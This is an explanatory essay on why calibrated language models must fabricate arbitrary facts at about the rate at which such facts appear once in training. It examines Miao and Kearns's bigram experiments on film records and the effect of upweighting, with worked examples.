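# Experiments on one-off training facts and how often language models fabricate

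## What the theory predicts and what a test must measure

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Researchers call its fluent, plausible but false statements hallucinations. An example is naming Christopher Nolan, rather than Denis Villeneuve, as the director of *Dune: Part Two*. Proposed causes include errors in the training data, out-of-date training data and networks too small to store everything they need to. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) identified a cause that would remain even with perfect data and unlimited capacity. They proved that a model whose probabilities are right on average must fabricate certain kinds of facts at roughly the rate at which facts of those kinds appear exactly once in its training data.

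A theorem about idealised data does not establish how actual training runs behave. Miao and Kearns, two computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the first experimental check in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They built training sets with a known share of one-off facts, trained models on them and counted the fabrications. The journal PNAS published the work in February 2026. Other groups have since repeated parts of it or extended it to models trained to protect privacy.

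### Facts with no pattern behind them

A model that has learned arithmetic can judge that 572 is smaller than 120,523 even if nobody ever wrote that inequality down, because it can apply a rule. No rule gives a person's birthday from their name, job or home town, so anyone who has never come across the date can only guess one of 365 days.

Kalai and Vempala call a fact systematic if it follows from rules and arbitrary if it doesn't. Their running example of an arbitrary fact is what a particular person ate for lunch, where, and on which day. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, as its example, since a reader couldn't work it out from any principle. The boundary is a little blurry. Someone who eats the same lunch at the same table every day is predictable, so Kalai and Vempala don't count that person's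 lunches as arbitrary facts. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts. A model may well get sums wrong too, but those errors have a different cause.

### Counting the facts that appear once

An invented town has twelve residents, whose names are public. A local source prints sentences that each state one resident's birthday, and the training data consists of ten of these sentences. Four give Ada's birthday, three give Bruno's, and one each gives Carla's, Dev's and Elin's.

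A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data, so this corpus has three. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training examples, here 3/10 = 0.30. Dividing by the number of distinct facts, which is five, would give 0.60, but the theorem does not use that quantity.

The missing mass is the probability that the next true statement drawn from the source is one the training data never contained. It depends on how often the source states each fact, which normally nobody can inspect, but in an invented town we can choose those frequencies. Suppose 35% of the source's sentences are about Ada, 25% are about Bruno, and 4% are about each of the other ten residents. Seven of those ten are absent from the training data, so the missing mass is 7 × 0.04 = 0.28.

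The monofact rate was 0.30, close to 0.28, and the two are reliably close in large samples. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed what is now called the Good–Turing estimate while breaking Enigma ciphers at Bletchley Park. It states that the share of a sample that occurs exactly once approximates the probability that the next draw will be something new. If we remove one sentence from the corpus, the other nine lack its fact exactly when that fact is a monofact, which is true for three of the ten sentences. A sentence therefore states a fact missing from the other nine in 30% of cases, and an eleventh sentence should state a fact missing from the first ten about as often.

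The estimate is more reliable when the sample size n is larger. Kalai and Vempala use a bound under which the monofact rate and the missing mass differ by at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.06. For ten examples, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing, and the close match in the town example is due to the numbers chosen for it.

### Calibration

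A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala applied this idea to models that generate statements. They look at whole statements rather than single words, because one fact can be worded in many ways and the probability of a particular word reveals little about the fact.

The procedure starts by sorting all possible statements into bins, so that the model gives roughly equal probability to the statements within a bin. Then comes a comparison, bin by bin, between the probability the model gives each statement and the average probability the source gives to statements in that bin. If the two agree everywhere, the model is calibrated. Write g(y) for the model's probability of statement y, p(B) for the source's total probability of bin B, and |B| for the number of statements in the bin. Then

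miscalibration = ½ × the sum, over all bins B and all statements y in B, of | p(B)/|B| − g(y) |

This is a total-variation distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of statements. Miao and Kearns use bins on a logarithmic scale, where each bin's lower edge is 0.9 times its upper edge. They got indistinguishable results with bins of equal probability.

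Suppose a model of the town gives each of the five recorded birthdays a probability of 0.14, or 0.70 in all. It spreads the remaining 0.30 evenly over the 7 × 365 = 2,555 statements that pair one of the seven missing residents with a possible date. The source gives the recorded birthdays 0.72 and the unrecorded ones 0.28. The model is off by 0.02 in each bin, and its miscalibration is half the sum of these differences, or 0.02.

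The model gets this very good score even though it gives Ada's birthday a probability of 0.14 and the source gives it 0.35. Calibration compares only averages within bins, so it can miss errors in individual probabilities. It also doesn't prevent fabrication. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's generated statements that are false. Since 364 of every 365 guesses about the missing residents are false, this model's hallucination rate is 0.30 × 364/365, just under 0.30.

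### The Kalai–Vempala bound

For any training method whatever, Kalai and Vempala proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the risk that an unlucky draw of facts and training data makes the bound fail. Whoever applies the bound chooses δ. The number m measures how rare true statements are, with at most e^(−m) of them for each false one. The bound ends with two error terms. The one with m allows for true statements not being rare enough, and the square root allows for finite sample size.

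Suppose 40% of 100,000 training examples are monofacts, the model's miscalibration is 0.10, there are a million false statements for each true one, and δ is 0.05. The rarity term is 3 × 0.000001/0.05 = 0.00006. The sampling term is √(6 × 4.79/100,000) = 0.017. The floor is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.00006 − 0.017 ≈ 0.28, so at least 28% of what the model generates must be false.

The error terms can be larger. Birthdays have only 364 false dates for each true one, which makes the rarity term 0.16 at the same δ. The sampling term alone is about 0.05 with the 10,000 training statements in Miao and Kearns's first experiment, although they call both terms negligible for realistic data sizes.

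The proof needs five assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from a single source that does not change.
- Each document contains at most one fact.
- Every statement in the training data is true.
- True statements are rare among the possible ones.
- Nothing in the training data favours one unseen statement over another. Each is equally likely to be true, and each has the same expected probability under the source.

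No real corpus satisfies all of these assumptions. Kalai and Vempala chose an unchanging world and error-free data because both make the model's task easier, and a lower bound on fabrication that holds there should also hold in worse conditions. They are less sure about the one-fact-per-document rule, and grant that putting several facts in a document might lower the true minimum. Facts also overlap in practice. For example, if someone ate at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, they have eaten there at some point.

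Even the invented town violates the last assumption, because a sentence giving Ada's birthday rules out her other 364 dates. A looser form of the theorem allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as the average one, and multiplies the rarity term by r. For the town, r is about 1.7.

The missing mass is the probability that the source gives to true statements absent from the training data, and the monofact rate estimates it. A calibrated model matches the source's total probability in every bin, so it must give about the same amount of probability to statements outside its training data. (Averaging within a bin can shift some of that probability onto recorded statements, but these are so few that the shift is tiny.) The model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and almost all unseen statements are false, so nearly all the probability it gives them goes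 to falsehoods.

A miscalibrated model can reduce this probability by at most its miscalibration, because total-variation distance limits how much two distributions can differ on any set of statements. Markov's inequality then turns this argument about averages into a claim that holds with probability 1 − δ, which is why δ appears in the denominator.

Kalai and Vempala show that the floor cannot be raised in general. They use a model built like the one for the town. It memorises the recorded facts and spreads a total probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over everything else. With high probability the model is almost perfectly calibrated, and it never hallucinates more often than the monofact rate.

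### The version with prompts

The 2024 theorem applies to text that a model generates without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to prompts and to models that may answer "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, combined this work with an argument that common benchmarks reward guessing.

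In this version each prompt, such as a request for a named person's birthday, has one correct answer, which chance picks from a list of possible answers independently of every other prompt. "I don't know" always counts as valid. The count now runs over prompts: a singleton is a prompt that occurs exactly once in the training data with a real answer, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

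error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration at one threshold

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining (the first stage, in which it learns to predict text) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. However, the 20% has to be a share of training examples, as in the formula, and the correction terms lower the bound. With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, these terms total about 0.02, so a calibrated model should get at least about 18% wrong. With 10,000 examples, the term in N alone is 0.90, which makes the bound useless for a small experiment.

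Miscalibration also has a weaker meaning here. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above a fixed threshold and the total probability the source gives to those same answers. The threshold is 1 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers. The 2025 and 2026 papers write this gap as δ, which is unrelated to the δ in the 2024 bound. An auditor can estimate the gap from samples alone, by checking how often the model gives training examples and its own outputs a probability above the threshold.

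Kalai and colleagues also give a reason to expect a small gap after pretraining. If the gap were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have reached an optimum.

The proof uses a second task, sorting valid answers from invalid ones in an even mix. The model becomes a classifier for this task if we accept every answer whose probability is above the threshold, and its error rate when generating is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, training cannot have depended on the date, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn after training. Any classifier is therefore wrong about such people half the time on average. This makes its overall error rate at least about half the missing mass, so the model's error rate when generating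 is at least about the full missing mass.

### Copying as an escape

A model that only repeats its training data never hallucinates, provided the data is true. In the town, such a model picks one of the ten sentences at random, so it states Ada's birthday with probability 0.40, Bruno's with probability 0.30 and each of the three monofacts with probability 0.10. Everything it prints is correct, even though the monofact rate is 0.30.

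The copier is consistent with the theorem because it is badly calibrated. Its probabilities exceed the source's by 0.05 on Ada, 0.05 on Bruno and 0.06 on each of the three monofacts. It gives the seven missing residents a total probability of zero, while the source gives them 0.28. Its miscalibration is half the sum of these gaps, or 0.28, which equals the missing mass. Any copier gives zero probability to everything outside the training data, so its miscalibration is at least as large as the missing mass. Subtracting 0.28 from the monofact rate leaves 0.02, the amount by which the Good–Turing estimate exceeded the missing mass. The theorem's sampling term allows for this error.

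Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that only copies its training data fails at the basic task of a language model, which is to approximate the distribution the data came from. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that such copying is the only way to avoid hallucination entirely within this framework. If there is any missing mass, a calibrated model must give some probability to statements outside its training data. Any model that does this, calibrated or not, has at most a K/|U| chance of giving no probability to false statements, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen statements.

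A model can predict text well and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that prints the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Its hallucination rate is below 1%, yet its prediction score worsens by less than seven bits per document, which is little for a long text. The theorem is therefore stated in terms of calibration rather than prediction score.

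Answering "I don't know" avoids fabrication as "yay" does, but is more useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes the inevitability of hallucination as a common misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain. Post-training pushes models toward abstaining, and Kalai and Vempala note that it made GPT-4 less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. This is consistent with their theory but doesn't test it, because their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration.

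### What an experiment can check

The bound sets a minimum and does not predict the actual rate. A model of the town that names a resident and a date at random chooses among 12 × 365 = 4,380 statements, twelve of them true. It is wrong 99.7% of the time but perfectly calibrated, because all its statements share one bin and the probability it gives each one matches the average there. Before error terms, the bound for this model is 0.30, less than a third of its actual rate.

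The bound is also loose for real models. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues observe that few references should be singletons, because books and papers are mentioned on home pages, CVs and publication servers, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. They suggest that the network stores such facts poorly. For country capitals, the singleton rate is about zero, so the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

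Testing the theorem requires measuring the monofact rate, the hallucination rate and miscalibration. The monofact rate only requires counting. The hallucination rate requires a complete list of the true statements, and miscalibration requires the source's own probabilities, which nobody has for text from the web. Kalai and Vempala expected experiments to be easier on synthetic data, where each fact has one standard wording. A test must also distinguish the hallucination rate in free generation, which the 2024 bound covers, from prompted inaccuracy, which is the error rate when the model is asked to complete a given fact.

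The strictest check with these numbers is whether any model's fabrication rate falls below the floor. The theorem is proved, so a rate clearly below the floor would point to a failed assumption, a faulty measurement or bad luck, which has probability at most δ.

The theorem does not guarantee that fabrication rises with the monofact rate. A higher monofact rate raises the lower bound on fabrication only if miscalibration doesn't grow along with it, and a model that already fabricates far more than the bound requires may not fabricate more when the bound rises. A steady rise in experiments would therefore show something the theorem doesn't already imply. Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equality and fitting coefficients to it, but the coefficients changed a good deal with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they used the bound as a guide to the direction of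 effects instead.

The remaining test is to hold the monofact rate fixed and try to lower the hallucination rate. If the monofact rate is 0.40 and the hallucination rate drops to 0.15, the theorem requires miscalibration of at least 0.25, less the error terms. A model that already had a miscalibration of 0.30 could make the same improvement with no change in calibration. Worse calibration also doesn't reduce hallucination by itself, since a model that grows overconfident in false statements becomes less calibrated and hallucinates more. The extra confidence has to go to true statements. The experiments try to do this by upweighting, which means giving some training examples extra copies or extra counts so that the model grows overconfident in them.

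## Bigram models trained on film facts

The simplest way to test the theorem is to change the monofact rate and see whether the fabrication rate changes with it. Miao and Kearns did this with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, using counts from the training data. Such a model is impractical for answering questions, but it takes so little compute that it can be trained thousands of times. Its workings are also simple enough to trace exactly where its false statements come from.

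### Three versions of the study

Miao and Kearns posted the study in February 2025, revised it in May 2025 and published it in PNAS on 19 February 2026. They trained bigram models on 5,000 examples in the first version and on 10,000 in the PNAS version, where they also moved the less successful ways of repeating facts to an appendix.

PNAS lists two reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology". The initials and affiliations match Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the theorem, and the first version thanks Kalai for helpful discussions. When a member of the US National Academy of Sciences contributes a paper, the member chooses the reviewers and PNAS names them. Reviewers of ordinary submissions stay anonymous. Kearns joined the academy in 2021, as Lerner reported in *Michael Kearns Elected to National Academy of Sciences* (2021), so he probably contributed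 this paper as a member.

The two people who proved the theorem can judge a use of it as well as almost anyone, but they are hardly neutral about evidence for it. The bigram results don't depend on their judgement, because Miao and Kearns put data online and Das and Srivastava have since repeated a version of the experiment.

### From film records to a training set

Each fact is a six-part record from IMDb, the online film database, giving an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. A record might read "Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, Dune: Part Two, Denis Villeneuve, Adventure, 2024". Each training document consists of one record, in line with the theorem's assumption of at most one fact per document. Miao and Kearns have the full list of true records, so they can check anything a model generates against it.

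They then decide how often the source repeats each record. Every record gets a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are enormous. With the smallest possible value set to 1,

probability of drawing x or more = x^(−γ)

where γ is the Pareto shape parameter. At γ = 4, one record in 16 draws a value of 2 or more, and one in 10,000 draws 10 or more. At γ = 1, half of the records draw 2 or more, one in ten draws 10 or more, and one in a thousand draws at least 1,000. Lowering γ therefore hands more and more of the source to a few records.

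All the copies together form the source. Miao and Kearns draw the training sample from it one record at a time and put each record back before the next draw, which keeps the draws independent, as the theorem requires. A record with fifty copies may therefore appear only once in the sample, and a record with a single copy may appear twice, so γ alone does not determine the monofact rate. Even if all records had the same number of copies, 10,000 draws from 100,000 records would give a monofact rate of about 90%, because some records would be drawn more than once. The same number of draws from 10,000 records would give about 37%. The monofact rate therefore has to be counted in the finished sample.

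Training the model is also just counting. It stores how often each item comes first in a record and how often each item follows each other item, and converts these counts into probabilities. To generate a statement, it picks a first item, then a successor to that item, and so on until it has six. The probability of a whole statement is

g(statement) = g(item 1) × g(item 2 | item 1) × … × g(item 6 | item 5)

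The model does not use an item's position in the record. If someone is the lead actor in one record and the director in another, the model pools the items that follow the name in both records, so it may output either a co-star or a genre after it.

Each model generates as many statements as it had training examples. A statement is false if it does not appear in the full list of true records, so a true record that was absent from the training sample still counts as correct.

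Miao and Kearns chose bigrams because models that look further back memorise the records better and hallucinate less, leaving less hallucination to measure. They report that trigram models, which use the previous two items, showed the same pattern.

### Fabrication against the monofact rate

In the first version, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 45% as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 80%. The monofact rate was close to 0% at γ = 1 and 80% at γ = 4. In the PNAS version, the monofact rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%, or about five percentage points for every ten-point increase in the monofact rate.

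Miscalibration rose with the monofact rate, although it was not deliberately varied in this part of the experiment. The Kalai–Vempala bound makes this rise unavoidable when the hallucination rate is only half the monofact rate, because miscalibration and the error terms must account for the other half. At a monofact rate of 100%, with 10,000 examples and δ at 0.05, miscalibration must be at least about 0.45. A well-calibrated model trained on the same data would have to fabricate almost all the time, far more often than these bigram models do.

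Miao and Kearns also broke miscalibration down by bin. As the monofact rate fell, miscalibration shrank towards zero in the bin of statements to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. They took the overall pattern as a sign that models learn better and are better calibrated when few facts appear only once in the training data.

Because the source's true probabilities are unknown for ordinary text, Miao and Kearns also tried a substitute for miscalibration that needs only the training sample and the model. For each bin B, it compares p̂(B), the share of training examples that fall in the bin, with g(B), the total probability the model gives to the bin:

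empirical divergence = the sum, over all bins B, of p̂(B) × log( p̂(B) / g(B) )

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is closely related to the quantity that language model training minimises. It correlated strongly with true miscalibration across the bigram models.

### Other ways of repeating the records

The first version also drew the numbers of copies from three other distributions. A Zipf distribution, in which an item's frequency falls steadily with its rank, is about as lopsided as a Pareto distribution and gave similar results.

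With a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, the monofact rate stayed between roughly 70% and 90% however Miao and Kearns set the mean and spread. Within that range, the rate's correlation with hallucination was much weaker. A Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, behaved like the Gaussian.

They attribute the narrow range to the bell curve, which gives most records a similar number of copies, so no record dominates the model's counts. Their settings also contributed. They fixed the standard deviation at half the mean, so doubling the mean doubles nearly every record's copies, and each record keeps the same share of the source. Apart from rounding to whole copies, changing the mean could do very little. Raising the mean of a Poisson distribution does reduce its relative spread, but this only makes the records more equal.

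The weak relation in the Gaussian runs isn't strong evidence against the main result. At the slope seen in the Pareto runs, going from 70% to 90% monofacts would raise the fabrication rate by only about ten points, and variation between samples could hide much of that. But the runs with a clear relation are also the ones in which a few records came to dominate the training data, so fabrication may have fallen because there were fewer monofacts or because that dominance grew.

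### How a bigram model fabricates

A small example shows what goes wrong inside the model. The training data consists of two records, shortened to film, director and year, for films by the same director: "Arrival, Villeneuve, 2016" and "Dune: Part Two, Villeneuve, 2024". Each record appears once, so the monofact rate is 100%.

The model begins with each film half the time, and "Villeneuve" always comes next. The year depends only on the item just before it, which is now the director's name. In the training data, "2016" and "2024" each follow that name once, so the model picks each year half the time, whichever film it began with. It therefore produces four statements equally often. Two are true, and the other two date *Arrival* to 2024 and *Dune: Part Two* to 2016, so the hallucination rate is 50%.

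In this kind of error, called splicing, the model starts in one record, reaches an item that also appears in a second record, and finishes in the second record. Every pair of neighbouring items in the result comes from the training data, but the result as a whole is false.

If the training data instead contains the *Arrival* record nine times and the *Dune* record once, the monofact rate is 1/10, or 10%. The model begins with *Arrival* 90% of the time and picks 2016 90% of the time, independently of the film. False statements have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the hallucination rate falls from 50% to 18% because the model now mostly generates the repeated fact. But the results for *Dune: Part Two* are worse than before, with 90% of statements about it giving the wrong year.

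If "Lady Bird, Gerwig, 2017" replaces the *Dune* record and each film again appears once, the two records have nothing in common. Every item has exactly one successor, so the model can only reproduce its training data. The monofact rate is 100% and the hallucination rate is zero. The same would be true of 10,000 records if no item appeared in more than one. The theorem permits this because a model that only copies its training data is badly calibrated whenever the source contains much that is missing from the sample.

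Miao and Kearns explain their Pareto results in a similar way. When some facts appear much more often than others, the pairs of items in those facts also appear more often, and the model memorises those transitions more firmly.

### Missing mass or overlap between facts

Splicing is a different cause of fabrication from the one the theorem describes, missing mass, which operates even when the facts have nothing in common. An example is the memorising model that Kalai and Vempala used to show that their floor cannot be raised. A bigram model of this kind cannot spread probability over all unseen statements as that model does, because it gives zero probability to any statement with a pair of neighbouring items that never appears in its training data.

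In the first version of the toy example, there need not be any missing mass at all. Suppose the two Villeneuve records are the entire source, each with probability one half. The training data then contains every true statement, yet half of the model's output is false. The model is even perfectly calibrated. It gives each of its four statements a probability of 0.25, and 0.25 is also the average probability the source gives them. (With only two examples the error terms are so large that the bound has no force.)

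A monofact rate of zero doesn't prevent splicing either. Duplicating a whole training set removes all its monofacts and doubles all of the model's counts. The factor of two cancels in the ratios between counts, so the model fabricates exactly as often as before. Miao and Kearns rely on the same cancellation when they give chosen records extra counts. A duplicated training set breaks the theorem's assumption of independent draws, so it isn't a counterexample. But it does show that a bigram model's hallucination rate depends on the relative sizes of its counts and has no direct connection to whether facts appear once or several times.

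Independent draws can even reverse the relation. Imagine a source in which every director has made exactly two films, the records share nothing else, and all of them are equally frequent. If a sample contains one of a director's films c₁ times and the other c₂ times, the share of false statements among those that pass through that director is 2c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)². Let a be the number of draws divided by the number of records in the source. For large samples, averaging over all directors gives

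monofact rate ≈ e^(−a)

hallucination rate ≈ 1/2 − (1 − e^(−2a))/(4a)

For 10,000 draws, the results are:

| Records in the source | Monofact rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 28% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 44% |

Here fabrication rises as the monofact rate falls. A sample from the largest source seldom includes both films by the same director, so the model can rarely splice them. A sample from the smallest source nearly always includes both, in similar numbers, which is close to the fifty-fifty case above. All three rows are consistent with the theorem because the model in the first row is extremely miscalibrated.

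The film data showed the opposite trend, and two features of the experiment can explain it. First, genres, years and busy directors recur across many films, so records overlap even in a sample of only monofacts. Second, Miao and Kearns lowered the monofact rate by making the numbers of copies more unequal, which reduces splicing, as in the nine-to-one example.

The amount of overlap also determines the height of the curve. In the six-part records the year comes directly after the genre, so the model predicts it from the genre alone. If there were 25 broad genres, each with films spread evenly over 20 years, the model would get the year right about once in 20 attempts, so at least 95% of its statements would be false. The measured maximum was about 50%. If the model works as described, the real records must overlap much less than that, perhaps because the genre entries combine several labels.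 The 50% figure is specific to these records, and a different set could give a very different slope.

Das and Srivastava's replication supports the same reading. They used another of Miao and Kearns's datasets, which has 10,000 invented biographies, each giving a name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. They drew a training sample with replacement and trained models that pick each item based on the previous one, two, three or four items. Every generated statement that was absent from the training data was false, so no splice matched a true biography that the sample had missed. Models that used three or more previous items rarely produced anything new, because they could splice two biographies only if both shared at least three consecutive items, which is unlikely in invented data. Using a longer context made fabrication rare instead of common without changing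 the monofact rate, which is a property of the training data.

They also trained similar models on 2,350 short customer reviews, which have more structure, so a splice might produce something acceptable. They labelled about 900 of the generated texts themselves, according to whether each could be a review, and asked four language models the same question. For contexts from one to six words, the share of outputs that failed this test closely followed the share that was absent from the training data. This is a looser standard than factual truth, but no review appeared more than once in the collection, so differences between these models cannot come from the monofact rate.

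Overlap between facts and their uneven repetition in the training data best explain the rising curve for bigram models. Missing mass plays an indirect part, because the same draws that leave many facts unseen also tend to produce many monofacts and, in the film data, many different records that share items. The sweep's results agree with the theorem's inequality, but they provide little evidence that missing mass drives the fabrication rate, because bigram models fabricate only by splicing.

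Changing γ also changes how many distinct records the training data contains. A sample of 10,000 made up only of monofacts has 10,000 distinct records. If 40% are monofacts, the remaining 6,000 examples can cover at most 3,000 more records, since each of those appears at least twice, so the total is at most 7,000. With no monofacts the maximum is 5,000, and under a strongly unequal Pareto distribution the real number would be far lower. In the film experiment, lower monofact rates therefore came with less varied training data, and less variety can reduce splicing by itself. Separating the two effects would require samples with different monofact rates but the same number of distinct facts and the same amount of overlap between them. Miao and Kearns did not include this comparison in the bigram sweep.

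## Giving some film facts extra weight

The sweep over monofact rates changed several features of the training data at once. In another bigram experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the training sample fixed and changed only the trained model, raising its confidence in some of the training statements before measuring fabrication again. Because the sample's monofact rate stayed the same, any change in fabrication had to come from the model's probabilities. Under the Kalai–Vempala bound, fabrication can fall well below the monofact rate only if the model is badly calibrated, so Miao and Kearns tested whether deliberately miscalibrating the model would reduce fabrication.

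### The procedure

The upweighting procedure edits the bigram model's starting and transition counts:

1. Train the model on the n training statements and keep its counts.
2. Pick k of the training statements at random.
3. For each picked statement, add one to the starting count of its first item and one to the count of each of its five transitions.
4. Divide the counts by their new totals to turn them back into probabilities.
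5. Generate statements from the altered model and measure its hallucination rate and miscalibration.
6. Return to the original counts and repeat with a larger k, until k = n.

Suppose item B follows item A c times in the training data, and A has C successors in all. Within the picked statements, the same two numbers are e and E. After upweighting,

probability of B after A = (c + e) / (C + E)

With one copy each of the two shortened Villeneuve records, "Arrival, Villeneuve, 2016" and "Dune: Part Two, Villeneuve, 2024", half of the model's statements are false. If we give the *Arrival* record extra weight, its counts go from one to two. The model then begins with *Arrival* two times in three and follows "Villeneuve" with 2016 two times in three. The probability of a false statement is now 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the hallucination rate falls from 50% to about 44%.

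If we pick both records, the rate returns to 50%, as it would if we duplicated the whole training set. In any sample, e = c and E = C when k = n, so upweighting has no effect once every statement has received an extra count.

This cancellation works only if a transition gains one count for every picked statement that contains it. The formula in the PNAS article, read literally, adds only one count, however many picked statements contain the transition. Under that rule, in a sample with nine copies of *Arrival* and one of *Dune*, picking every statement would change the counts from 9 and 1 to 10 and 2 and raise the hallucination rate from 18% to 28%. Miao and Kearns report that the effect cancels, so they presumably added one count per occurrence.

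The monofact rate stays fixed because it is calculated from the original sample, without the extra counts. The theorem allows this because it covers any training method, including one that counts some examples twice.

### What happened to fabrication

Miao and Kearns ran the procedure on samples of 5,000 statements at several fixed monofact rates. (The PNAS article gives 10,000 as the sample size for its bigram models, but its upweighting plots still use 5,000.) The smallest k above zero was 312, about 6% of the sample. At that setting miscalibration jumped, and fabrication fell by up to half. Miscalibration then returned to its starting level as k approached 5,000. The empirical divergence, their substitute for miscalibration that can be computed without knowing the source, rose and fell with it. They tried no value between 0 and 312, so we can't tell from the results how few statements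 would have been enough.

The largest reductions came in samples with high monofact rates. One reason to expect this is that these samples had the most fabrication to remove. Another is that when a few records dominate a sample, a random pick mostly returns those records in about the same proportions, so adding more of them hardly changes the ratios between counts. In the sample with nine copies of *Arrival* and one of *Dune*, upweighting one random statement lowers the hallucination rate from 18.0% to 17.9% on average. When every record is a monofact, all the counts start equal, and each pick changes the ratios by giving one record extra weight.

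The theorem implies that lowering the hallucination rate at a fixed monofact rate raises the minimum possible miscalibration. In the first version of the study, a monofact rate of 80% went with a hallucination rate of about 45%. With 5,000 examples and δ at 0.05, the sampling term is 0.08, so miscalibration had to be at least 0.80 − 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.27. If upweighting halved the hallucination rate at that monofact rate, miscalibration had to be at least about 0.50. The reported jump in miscalibration is consistent with this, although a model already above 0.50 would not have needed any increase.

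The PNAS article is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. According to its methods section, miscalibration and hallucination both rise at first as k grows, then decline to the baseline, but in its results section miscalibration rises while hallucination falls. The abstract and discussion also describe a fall, so the sentence in the methods section is probably a mistake.

Upweighting can also raise the hallucination rate. If the one statement picked from the nine-to-one sample is the *Dune* record, the counts become 9 and 2, and the rate rises from 18% to 30%, because the model now starts with *Dune* more often but "Villeneuve" still usually leads to 2016. In their discussion, Miao and Kearns expect upweighting to work better if it targets monofacts, since random picks may waste effort on facts the model has already learned well. But in a bigram model, upweighting a monofact can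 raise the rate if the monofact shares an item with a much more frequent record.

### Where the probability goes

Miao and Kearns attribute the fall in fabrication to a shift in the model's confidence. Upweighting makes the model overconfident in the picked facts, which moves probability into the bins of statements to which it assigns high probability. This leaves less for the bottom bins, where the model's probabilities do not separate monofacts from plausible falsehoods. They call this imbalance between the bins "polarity". Polarity also grew in the earlier sweep as the monofact rate fell, even though total miscalibration shrank. They conclude that the direction of the miscalibration matters more than its size.

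That conclusion agrees with the theorem, under which miscalibration allows fabrication to fall but doesn't cause it to. The claim that probability moves to facts the model has already learned well is harder to reconcile with the procedure, which picks statements at random, regardless of the model's ratings. In a sample with 80% monofacts, about 250 of the 312 picked statements would be monofacts, and before the procedure these had no more support in the training data than the thousands of monofacts left out. They are in the top bins afterwards because the procedure put them there. The claim therefore fits least well at high monofact rates, where the effect was largest.

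A more direct explanation is that upweighting a record strengthens all its transitions together. When the model starts on that record and reaches an item that other records share, it is less likely to splice in another record. Only the upweighted records improve, and other records that share items with them get worse. After the extra count for *Arrival*, two in three of the model's statements about *Dune: Part Two* have the wrong year, up from one in two.

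### How much one extra count can do

Halving the rate from 45% means that about 22 of every 100 statements change from false to true. That is a lot to expect from counting 6% of the sample one extra time.

We can treat the altered model as a mixture that, at each step, follows either the original counts or the extra ones. For the first item, the probability of following an extra count is 312/5,312, or 0.059. For later items, it depends on the preceding item. For example, it is one third after an item that occurs twice in the sample, once in a picked statement. Averaged over everything the model generates, the probability is again 0.059 at each step, provided that no name appears in two different positions. A statement has six steps, so at most 6 × 0.059 = 0.35 of all statements involve an extra count. The altered model generates the rest just as the original would.

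A fall of 0.22 is within this limit, so arithmetic alone doesn't rule out the halving. But the extra counts would have to act mainly on statements that would otherwise have been false. Because the picks were random, only about 45% of the affected statements fit that description. If upweighting corrected all of these and made none of the others false, fabrication would fall by 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.16, from 45% to 29%.

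Even 29% is far too optimistic, because an extra count often leads the model from one record into another and so creates a splice. An invented sample gives a better idea of the size. Let it contain 5,000 monofacts in 2,500 pairs, where the two records in a pair share a director and nothing else, like the two Villeneuve films. The model fabricates half the time. If the procedure picks a share s of the records, a pair with no picked record or two picked records still fabricates at 50%, and a pair with one picked record fabricates at 4/9. Weighting each pair by its number of counts gives

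hallucination rate = (3 + 2s + s²) / (6(1 + s))

With 312 records picked, s is 0.062 and the rate is 49.1%, less than one percentage point below the starting rate. The lowest rate this procedure can reach is 47.1%, with about 41% of the records picked.

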